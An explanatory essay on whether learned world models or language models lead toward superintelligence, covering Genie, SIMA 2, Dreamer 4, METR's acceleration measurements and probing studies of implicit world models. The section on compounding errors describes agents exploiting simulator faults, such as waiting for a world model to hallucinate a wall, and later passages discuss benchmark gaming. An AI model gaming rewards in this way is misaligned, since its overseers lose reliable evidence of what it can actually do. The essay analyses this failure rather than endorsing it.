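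An agent that practises in one game can memorize its menus and maps, but across thousands of unrelated worlds memorizing stops helping, and the agent has to learn what the worlds have in common. DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA 2 learned in only ten environments, seven of them commercial games that the company had to license. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) credits the computer scientist Jeff Clune with a more ambitious idea, in which an agent never stops learning in a space that includes every type of environment, and a neural network computes what happens next in each.

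Besides a world to act in, an agent needs tasks of the right difficulty and a way to tell whether it succeeded. Commercial games often show a message when a player completes a task, but generated worlds have no such built-in messages. DeepMind relies on its language model, Gemini, to set the tasks and judge the attempts.

In *Our Path to Superintelligence*, Odyssey makes the larger claim that the environment a mind grows up in largely sets the limit on what it can become (Cameron, 2026). Cameron compares hand-built games to a world where fire is the only possible source of energy, so even a brilliant civilization could never invent a better one. Language models have a similar limit, in this view, because people also build their reinforcement learning environments by hand. A learned world could change in response to the agents in it, and each would push the other to improve. Cameron believes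 this could produce intelligence far beyond what language models alone allow.

Odyssey's PROWL-1 is an early version of this loop. An agent explores a game to find situations that the world model predicts wrongly, and Odyssey adds these failures to the training data. As the model improves, the agent has to search harder for mistakes. But the corrections come from the game, which shows what should have happened. To correct a model of the physical world this way, someone would need robots or cameras to record what happens in each situation.

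Cameron also expects agents to learn a lot from each other, since each agent's progress changes the world for the rest. Odyssey illustrates this with five agents that begin by scattering and end by attacking as a team. However, opponents can provide a rising challenge without anyone generating new worlds. The five agents learned teamwork in StarCraft II, a hand-built game with fixed rules. Go also has fixed rules, and programs that practised against themselves became better than any human player.

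Raising the limit on what agents can learn in a world also doesn't bring them closer to that limit. Cats and people live in the same physical world, but only people have developed algebra. The limit may also be low in a learned world, because it can only reproduce regularities in its training data. An agent practising inside a model trained on footage from 1900 would never discover nuclear power there.

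Fei-Fei Li's argument for spatial intelligence often appears alongside these two, but it claims less. The SIMA Team cites her 2025 essay, whose title calls spatial intelligence AI's next frontier, together with a 1983 book by the psychologist Howard Gardner. Gardner considered spatial intelligence one of several separate kinds of intelligence. If he was right, machines could master it and still be far from AGI. Li's claim that AI lacks an important ability could be true even if superintelligence comes by another route or never comes. The ability has commercial value either way. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that the chip maker AMD recently bought her company, World Labs, for $8.2 billion.

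### What Genie 3 and Genie 4 generate

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a text description into a world that a user can move through in real time, at 24 frames a second and 720p resolution. It computes each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action. It doesn't store a 3D map, so when the user turns round, it has to reconstruct what was there from past frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this visual memory reaches back about a minute. A user can also type in an event, such as a change in the weather.

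Genie 4 followed as a research preview on 27 October 2026, and Mynavi News reports that Google opened it to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes the model as more realistic and more interactive. It generates sound, including speech from characters who talk with the user, and users can change the world by typing while it is running. Gemini models help interpret the user's requests and plan what happens next.

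Sources disagree about how long a Genie 4 world lasts. Google's page says a few minutes, The Indian Express says the scene stays consistent for up to two, and Mynavi News gives about one minute of continuous use. Google also announced a few minutes for Genie 3, but *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) gives a limit of 60 seconds for the first public version. TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds* reports from a Google talk that Genie 3's worlds stayed coherent for about a minute before they dissolved into chaotic images. Google has since raised the public limit for Genie 3 to three minutes, which is longer than Mynavi's figure for Genie 4. Genie 4 therefore improves on Genie 3 mostly in realism, sound and control. An experienced Minecraft player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so even the longest of these sessions is far too short for a task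 of that length.

Google admits other limits. Details drift and objects can change or disappear, especially in long sessions. Genie 4 can't reproduce real places exactly, often garbles text unless the user's description supplied it, and has trouble with several independent agents in one world. That last weakness is a problem for Cameron's hope that agents will learn from each other.

The most serious restriction for training may be on what the agent can do. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) notes that Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button. An agent could learn to find a kitchen with these controls, but not to crack an egg. Google has also shown Genie 4 simulating a humanoid robot that plays checkers. A Gemini model breaks the task into steps and sends them to Genie 4 as text captions. But a caption such as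 "pick up the piece" already describes the result, whereas a real robot sends commands to its motors, and the piece moves only if the fingers close in the right place. The demonstration shows that Genie 4 can illustrate a plan, which is much easier than predicting whether the plan would work.

### How an agent learns from imagined experience

Dreamer 4 shows in detail how an agent can learn inside a world model. After Hafner and colleagues have trained the world model on recorded play, learning goes as follows:

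1. **Encode.** A network compresses the video frames from a recorded moment of play into latents.
2. **Imagine.** The agent's policy chooses an action and the world model predicts the next latent. They take turns until they have produced a rollout, none of which happened in the real game.
3. **Score.** One network estimates the reward at each step. Another, the value network, estimates how much reward is still to come.
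4. **Update.** Training makes an action more likely if the rollout went better than the value network expected, and less likely if it went worse.
5. **Check.** The researchers run the finished policy in the real game and count its successes.

The score for step t, called the return, is

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward and vₜ is the value network's estimate. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets relative to that estimate. The update depends on the sign of Rₜ − vₜ. If the estimate vₜ is 0.6 and the return Rₜ is 0.8, the action becomes more likely.

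The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. Dreamer 4 uses 0.997, so a reward loses half its weight every 231 steps, or about 11.5 seconds of play. Reaching a diamond typically takes 24,000 steps, so its reward would shrink by a factor of about 10³¹. Hafner and colleagues avoid this by defining 20 smaller tasks, each with its own reward, and prompting the agent with a fixed sequence of tasks leading to the diamond. People therefore did part of the long-range planning, as they did for V-JEPA 2's robot arm.

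Dreamer 4 learns nothing from the final check, because it trains only on recordings and its own rollouts. The earlier Dreamer in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) played the real game while it learned, so new experience could correct its world model. All of the Minecraft agents trained this way in that paper found diamonds within 100 million steps, about 58 days of continuous play. A physical robot can't safely make beginner's mistakes for that long, which is the main reason to want an agent that can learn offline.

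### Errors that compound and errors that pay

Small errors add up quickly in a rollout. Suppose each frame is right with probability 0.999 and errors are independent. A 60-second rollout at 24 frames a second has 1,440 frames, so the chance that all of them are right is

0.999¹⁴⁴⁰ ≈ 0.24

Over ten minutes, the chance falls to about one in 1.8 million. To get a perfect minute 90% of the time, the model could average only one error per roughly 14,000 frames.

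A world model's errors aren't independent, because one mistake makes the next more likely. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) warns that small errors can accumulate until they break a robot's control. But many mistakes are harmless, such as a leaf that changes colour, and a planning agent such as V-JEPA 2-AC keeps checking the real scene. An agent that trains on rollouts doesn't have that protection, and will learn the wrong lesson from an event that could never have happened.

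Better methods can slow the drift. Dreamer 4's world model predicts clean latents directly, while many video models predict the direction from noise to the clean version. With scale and the rest of the design unchanged, predicting clean latents reduced the Fréchet video distance (a measure of how far generated video is from real video) from 124 to 57.

A more serious problem is that an agent choosing the plan that looks best tends to choose one whose chances the world model overestimates. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that would each succeed half the time, and the world model's estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. The plan that looks best will appear to have about a 75% chance of success, but its true chance is still 50%. With 10,000 plans, the best will appear to have a chance of nearly 90%. Comparing more plans with the same world model can therefore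 make the agent more confident without improving its results.

An agent could exploit a fault in Oasis, an earlier world model of Minecraft. When a person placed a few blocks, the model soon hallucinated large structures that nobody had built. An agent rewarded for building a wall inside Oasis might learn to place three blocks and wait for the model to hallucinate the rest. Hafner and colleagues took precautions to keep their own world model from predicting success too readily. The model doesn't receive the agent's task as an input, so it can't predict success just because the agent is aiming for it. They also excluded a set of clips chosen for their successes from its prediction training. And they penalized the policy for straying far from human play, which should also keep it in situations covered by the model's training data.

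Researchers can measure a world model's optimism by running the same robot policies in the model and in reality. *ProWorld* (2026) did this for 12 combinations of policy and task and found a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and real success rates, compared with 0.67 for Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano. But by its fitted line, a policy that always fails in reality would succeed about 18% of the time in the simulation. Training on recordings of failures reduced this to about 11%. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging early results from a similar test of eight policies. It comes from Runway, a video-generation company that also sells world models.

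A simulator with this bias can still rank existing policies, because better ones tend to score higher. Training an agent inside it is riskier, because the agent would be rewarded for some of its failures and could learn to repeat them. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* makes the same objection to Google's hopes for Genie 4, warning that an agent may become very good at solving problems that exist only in the simulation.

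### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

Dreamer 4 is the clearest evidence that imagined practice can work in a complicated setting. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and did not let it play the game itself during training. They then tested it in 1,000 hour-long runs, each starting in a random new world with no items. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of the runs, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%.

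No agent before Dreamer 4 had obtained a diamond in Minecraft by learning only from recordings. OpenAI's VPT, which had about 100 times as much data as Dreamer 4, mostly got no further than making sticks. An agent built on Gemma 3, a vision-language model, imitated the same human players and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of its runs. Even before any imagined practice, a policy built on Dreamer 4's world model did better than the one built on Gemma. This favours video prediction over language as preparation for acting, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the world model was trained on all the Minecraft recordings, while the researchers fine-tuned Gemma only on the parts relevant to the tasks.

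The researchers also asked a person to carry out 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14 of them in Dreamer 4, compared with 5 in the large version of Oasis. But Dreamer 4's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and the items in a player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

Dreamer 4's policy worked in maps it had never seen, but always in the same game. Its world model generalized somewhat further in predicting the effects of actions. In one experiment, the researchers supplied players' actions only for footage of Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and video alone for the game's two other dimensions, which look completely different. In those dimensions, the model still achieved 76% to 80% of the benefit of full action data, depending on the measure of image quality. But a model trained without any footage of one of these dimensions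 predicted it poorly.

This result matters for scaling because the internet has a great deal of video but few records of what people did to cause each change. In another test, 100 hours of recorded actions gave at least 85% of the benefit of having all 2,541 hours. The start-up General Intuition is relying on the scarcer kind of data by training on gaming clips that come with the player's actions, as De Witte describes in *World Models*.

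### SIMA 2 in games and in Genie's worlds

SIMA 2 is a better test of generality because it has to play new games. It is a small Gemini model that the SIMA Team fine-tuned mainly on human play and then improved with reinforcement learning. It sees the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse. It succeeds about twice as often as its predecessor and comes close to human players in the games it trained on. Without this training, the same Gemini model completed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, so general knowledge from text and images did not by itself give the models the skill to act.

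The team then tested SIMA 2 on two games it had never played. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor did so in two. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, it could find a campfire and use unfamiliar menus. The games are also hard for new players, who succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks.

This is real generalization, but SIMA 2 learned the underlying skills in hand-built games. To test the unlimited curriculum, the team let it practise in cities that Genie 3 generated. Gemini set tasks, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom, although it hadn't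 practised in those landscapes.

This experiment is the most direct evidence for DeepMind's argument, but it is limited. Most of the tasks involved navigating to something. Genie 3 generated both the cities and the landscapes, so the agent may have learned habits that work in Genie's worlds but not in the real one. The team presents the experiment as a first step and hopes to transfer these skills to robots.

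The training also made the model worse at other tasks. SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team calls these losses minor, and points out that fine-tuning on actions alone can destroy a model's other abilities. The losses are still a bad sign for the view that practice in simulated worlds brings general intelligence. But fine-tuning a small model on unusual data often causes some forgetting, so a model that learned from text and simulated worlds together from the start might do better.

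### Whether better-looking video means better decisions

Video generators are becoming more realistic, but this doesn't necessarily make them more useful to an agent. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *World-in-World*. Their agent compares generated videos of several plans, acts on the most promising one and then plans again. All four tasks ran in conventional simulators. The first three used 3D scans of real buildings, and the last used a robot arm.

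| Task | Starting policy | Without a world model | With the best world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a partly hidden object | Vision-language model | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Reach the place shown in a photo | Vision-language model | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Explore, then answer a question (score) | Vision-language model | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Handle objects with a robot arm | Vision-language model | 44.5% | 46.5% |
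| Handle objects with a robot arm | 3D diffusion policy | 24.0% | 44.7% |

World models helped most when the agent needed to know what it would see from somewhere else, and less when it had to move objects. With the robot arm, the vision-language model had only four more successes in 200 attempts when it used a world model, which could easily be luck. A weaker policy that succeeded 24% of the time without a world model improved a lot with one, but only to the level the vision-language model had reached on its own. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of viewpoint.

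Good decisions depended more on how closely the video followed the agent's intended actions than on how realistic it looked. Stable Video Diffusion, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 61.0% on the recognition task after fine-tuning on examples of actions and their results. Wan2.1, about nine times as large, scored 58.3% without this fine-tuning. However, Runway's Gen-4, a commercial generator, achieved the best recognition score without fine-tuning. Another benchmark, *WorldArena* (2026), found that the commercial models with the highest visual scores showed little advantage on measures relevant to robotics.

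In the same study, increasing the fine-tuning data 200-fold, from 400 to 80,000 examples, raised recognition accuracy by 3.1 percentage points for Wan2.1 and 4.2 for Stable Video Diffusion. Letting the agent imagine an average of 11 futures per episode instead of 3 raised accuracy by 7.6 points for Stable Video Diffusion. At this modest level of search, the benefit of considering more options outweighed the risk of choosing one that only looked good.

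The world models worked in buildings that had not appeared in their fine-tuning data, though the simulator and the set of actions were the same. Zhang and colleagues warn that in unfamiliar settings a video model may ignore the agent's action and show whatever usually happens in web video.

### Robot policies built on video models

Several companies now turn a video model directly into a robot policy, without having the robot practice in a simulated world first. Developers have usually started with a vision-language model and taught it to output movements. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* argues that such a model has learned to describe a mug but not to predict what happens when a gripper closes on it. A "world action model" starts from a video model instead and learns to predict the robot's actions, often together with video of what will follow. The robot maker 1X (2026) uses a video-trained world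 model as a policy for its humanoid NEO.

Runway's Praxis-1, from September 2026, is an openly available example. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 is now available*, it takes camera images, the robot's current state and a task, and predicts the actions to carry out. Germanidis, Runway's co-chief executive, justifies the approach in *Runway* by arguing that robot data is limited while video is practically infinite. Runway sponsors the newsletter that published the essay.

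Runway says that learning from video gives Praxis-1 a head start on a new type of robot. Developers still fine-tune the model on data from their own robots, so this is a modest claim about how well it generalizes. NVIDIA likewise says that world action models adapt to new robots with fewer demonstrations, but it has a commercial interest because it sells the models and the chips. If these claims hold up, they support the idea that predicting video prepares a model well for physical work. But these policies learn from recordings and demonstrations rather than by practising in generated worlds, so the claims are not evidence for the unlimited curriculum.

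### World models of computers

Developers also build world models of computer environments. Runway's Solaris, for example, generates a software interface in real time as the user types or drags the mouse. The same approach suits a text terminal, where the state is the computer's files and running programs, the action is a typed command, and the observation is the text that appears in reply. But a developer can easily copy a real computer and let an agent practise on the copy, where every command has exactly the right effect. A learned model is more useful for systems that nobody can copy, such as a bank's live website.

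## The case that language models get there first

Language models have improved fastest at computer work, where an agent can practise on an exact copy of a computer as often as its developers like. People who expect language models to be the first to reach superintelligence base their argument on this progress. They argue that the models already do most intellectual work whose results can be checked, that the models are also speeding up AI research, and that if the models turn out to lack a physical world model, they can help build one later.

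In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) rejects this argument but calls it almost the default story of AI progress. He cites the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who imagines data centres full of automated researchers improving their methods until they can solve robotics and everything else. The argument is about speed and doesn't require text to be enough for superintelligence. Even if LeCun is right that human-level AI needs a new kind of world model, a language model could write the code for it.

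World models are also at an earlier stage than language models. Oliver Cameron of Odyssey told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", comparable to a language model from 2019.

### Work that can be checked

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers give it tasks with definite answers, such as writing programs and proving theorems. Software checks each attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, doesn't require video or forecasts of physical states. Transformer credits it with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

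METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this progress with a measure called the time horizon. Its researchers estimate how long a skilled person needs for each task, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was up to 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

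A model with a 27-hour horizon can't do half of all 27-hour jobs. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, so the human times are those of a skilled newcomer, not of someone who knows the project. Success also varies widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

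The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. But when Epoch AI examined whether progress had sped up, the three measures that showed acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily verify an answer. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

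The most striking result is in mathematics. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

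This is strong evidence against the view that a system must learn from the physical world before it can reason deeply about anything. Developers train Claude on text and images, and do not train it to predict how objects will move. However, a proof is the most favourable kind of task for a language model. Unlike a robot loading a dishwasher, a model writing a proof has the whole problem stated in symbols, encounters nothing unexpected along the way, and gets an exact verdict from the checker.

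Language models also do worse on intellectual work that nobody can check automatically. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that METR asked models to design an AI evaluation for its own research. METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, although the best model had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar test, in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

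### AI that speeds up AI research

The best support for the second step of the argument is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, examining internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. On Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

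Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, without AI's help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that suggests faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The two views are partly compatible, since a company can also spend more on things other than training, such as staff, data and experiments.

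Outsiders can't check most of the key evidence because Anthropic redacted it. The company said publishing it could help competitors speed up their research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld relevant information from METR because it considered the information too sensitive. METR found several plausible interpretations for much of the redacted evidence it did see. It gave little weight to polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

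AI is mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers, not replacing them. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes passages of the assessment that describe some signs that fully autonomous work will matter more soon. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarizes METR's view: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

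METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried to measure this assistance in a randomized pilot. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups had AI, the speed-up measures the benefit of a newer model over an older one, and only on one task.

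OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, while the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents were much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

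Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a 27-hour horizon as a description of real research, but less of one for the claim that AI is speeding research up. An assistant that fails half the time can still save hours if its user can quickly spot the failures.

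Faster research helps world models too. The coding agents that improve Claude can also write training code for a video model, and Google DeepMind already uses Gemini to set and judge the tasks that SIMA 2 practises in Genie's worlds. If research speeds up in general, a world model could still be the first system to reach superintelligence, even if language models did much of the research behind it.

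### Robots, and building the missing part later

Automated researchers could propose a new architecture for a physical world model, write the code and run the training. They could not deduce from text how much force it takes to crack a particular egg, so they would need recordings or robots. The amount of robot data needed may be manageable. V-JEPA 2-AC learned to control an arm from under 62 hours of robot video, although its encoder had first learned from a million hours of ordinary video. Automated researchers would also look for better methods, which could reduce the amount further.

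Language models may also learn physical skills without a separate world model. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's announcement that Fable 5.2 is substantially better than earlier Claude models at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. Anthropic's video shows robots solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture. On RoboDojo, a benchmark in which the model controls a simulated two-arm robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 beat other frontier models tested in the same setup and most systems built specifically for robots.

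If these results hold up outside Anthropic's tests, they weaken the case that robots need a model trained to predict video. But a video of completed tasks doesn't show the failure rate, and RoboDojo is a simulation. A bottle cap also stays still while the model computes its next move, whereas a robot has 0.4 seconds to catch a falling glass.

Driving is a good example of a skill that reading alone doesn't teach. According to Transformer's article, its writer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a driving test in Florida. Language models have been trained on far more writing about cars than any teenager has read, but they still can't drive.

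### The Othello experiment

A language model that controls a robot or plans an experiment may get its expectations about the world from an implicit world model learned by predicting text. The best-known evidence for this comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was written as a sequence of squares, with a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The network was given no picture of the board and no rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorizing games could not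 explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers left every game that began with a particular one of them out of the training data, the network still made almost no illegal moves in those games.

The researchers then tested whether the network's internal activations encode the board. They used a probe, a small second network that takes those activations and predicts whether each square is black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. Because a probe might have been computing the board itself, they also tried one on a transformer with random weights, and it was wrong about a quarter of the time. Most of the information therefore came from what the original network had learned.

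A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tested the effect of changing the network's activations. Partway through a game, they adjusted the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, for example from white to black. If the network relied on the internal board, it should then predict the moves that were legal on the altered board. In 1,000 cases, its predictions differed from those moves by about 0.1 squares on average, compared with about 2.6 when the researchers left the activations alone. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

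Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network's internal code was simpler than it had seemed. It recorded each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. By labelling the discs the same way, the researchers could read the board from a weighted sum of the activations.

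The network may still have no general rule for how discs flip. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) found many narrow rules inside it, each for a particular pattern of squares, which together give the right board most of the time. In Mitchell's terms, this is somewhere between a look-up table and an orrery.

Later work extends the finding to larger models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven types of language model on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the activations for Texas with those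 for California, the answer became Sacramento. The model was using an intermediate fact about the world, but that fact is fixed, while predicting where a sliding glass will stop requires a model of how things change.

### The New York taxi study

Transformer contrasts the Othello result with a study of taxi routes that reached the opposite conclusion. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on trips through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The trained models almost always proposed a legal next turn, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. By the standards of the first Othello tests, the models had learned the map.

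Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the map was coherent. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and are heading for the same place, the same onward routes are open to both, so a model with a true map should accept the same continuations for both. A model trained on shortest routes passed this test only about one time in ten. Models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes also often failed to tell different corners apart. When the researchers reconstructed the street map from the models' directions, it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

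These faults hardly mattered until the researchers began replacing some of the model's chosen turns with other legal ones, as a road closure might. With detours at 1% of turns, the share of trips that reached their destination fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. At that rate, about a third of 40-turn trips would include at least one detour, so the drop suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a trip fail.

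Models trained on random wandering through the city handled detours much better than those trained on efficient routes. In the same paper, an Othello model trained on random games passed the coherence tests, while one trained on championship games did not. Experts rarely get into strange positions, so their records contain little about what to do there. This could be as much of a problem for video models as for language models, since most footage shows people doing ordinary things competently.

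These were small transformers trained on only one task, whereas a frontier language model's training data also includes maps and travel guides. But Vafa and colleagues also found that large language models could solve simple seating puzzles while failing the coherence tests on them, and in 2025 they reported a similar gap in a transformer that predicted planetary orbits well. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a coherent world model unless the test includes situations absent from the training data.

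### What general agents must contain

In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about what must be true of every agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of goals, rather than examining a particular network.

The theorem assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, which has a finite number of states. The transition probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Goals can be chains of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent must be competent at all of these goals, meaning its chance of success at each is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible chance is 80%, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

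The proof recovers the transition probabilities using only the agent's choices between goals. Suppose an agent will push a glass off a table 100 times, with a new glass after each breakage, and each push has an 80% chance of breaking the glass. The agent's first move commits it to the goal of breaking either at most k glasses or more than k. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 60 and "at most k" when k is 90. Its choice switches at k = 80, the first value for which "at most k" is the likelier outcome, with a 54% chance. Dividing 80 by 100 gives the probability of breakage. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model.

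An imperfect agent can switch a little too early or too late. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 19 percentage points if the agent can handle goals with up to 11 subgoals, 6 points with up to 101, and 0.6 points with up to 10,001. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model.

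Agents that consider only the next step are an exception. To break a glass with a single push, an agent has to know that the glass is more likely to break on tiles than on carpet, but it would make the same choice whether the chances were 80% and 20% or 60% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that no one can infer useful bounds on the probabilities from such an agent's choices. An agent can therefore react well from moment to moment without a world model, which is part of what Brooks had in mind.

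The theorem supports the claim that a general agent contains a world model, but not the claim that developers must train it as one. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent learned, so it applies whether the agent learned from text prediction, trial and error, or video. "Contains" means only that the probabilities can be calculated from the agent's choices. The agent's network might not store them in any one place or use them when it plans.

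The theorem therefore can't be used to rule out language models, but it does imply that a model that badly misjudges how objects fall and break can't be competent at every long task involving them, however good it is at mathematics. The taxi models are consistent with this. They failed when forced off their usual routes, so they were not competent at all goals, and the theorem gave no reason to expect them to have a coherent map. No real agent meets the theorem's conditions exactly, because the world is only partly visible and no agent is competent at everything.

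### Whether superintelligence needs practice

Reed objects to the language-first argument because nobody becomes good at most things without practice, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. He thinks models have improved at whatever developers let them practise. He cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, in which an engineer spends a week on each environment to correct a single failure in a leading model.

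Programming is a special case because programs are text, and the internet has a huge record of programmers' work. For most other jobs, it has mainly descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. As a small example, he says Claude can write well about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

Reed argues that methods for learning from less data, a commonly proposed solution, don't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. He doesn't think simulation can fill the gap either, because researchers in a sealed data centre would not know whether success in a simulation was real. On SWE-bench, a programming test, the software's human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, a company finds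 out what customers will pay for a new product by offering it to them.

Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields will require companies to deploy AI throughout the economy and learn from the results, which takes time. An AI that improved itself only against benchmarks would seem to approach superintelligence but would mostly be getting better at the benchmarks.

His distinction between describing a task and doing it gives some support to world models, since a video of someone repairing a pump records the repair itself. But video leaves out how hard the person pulled and why they stopped. His doubts about simulation also apply to agents that practise in generated worlds.

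The best reply to Reed is that people learn on the job. A new employee starts with no data about the job and becomes useful within months. An AI that could learn this quickly at work would not need the practice beforehand. Reed doubts that automated researchers could develop a method for learning this quickly without varied real problems to test it on. This is the weakest part of his case, because researchers already have thousands of games, software projects and scientific problems. They can hold some back and measure how quickly a system learns them, as DeepMind did when it tested SIMA 2 on games the agent had never played. Nobody knows whether a method that learns new games quickly would also learn to run a company.

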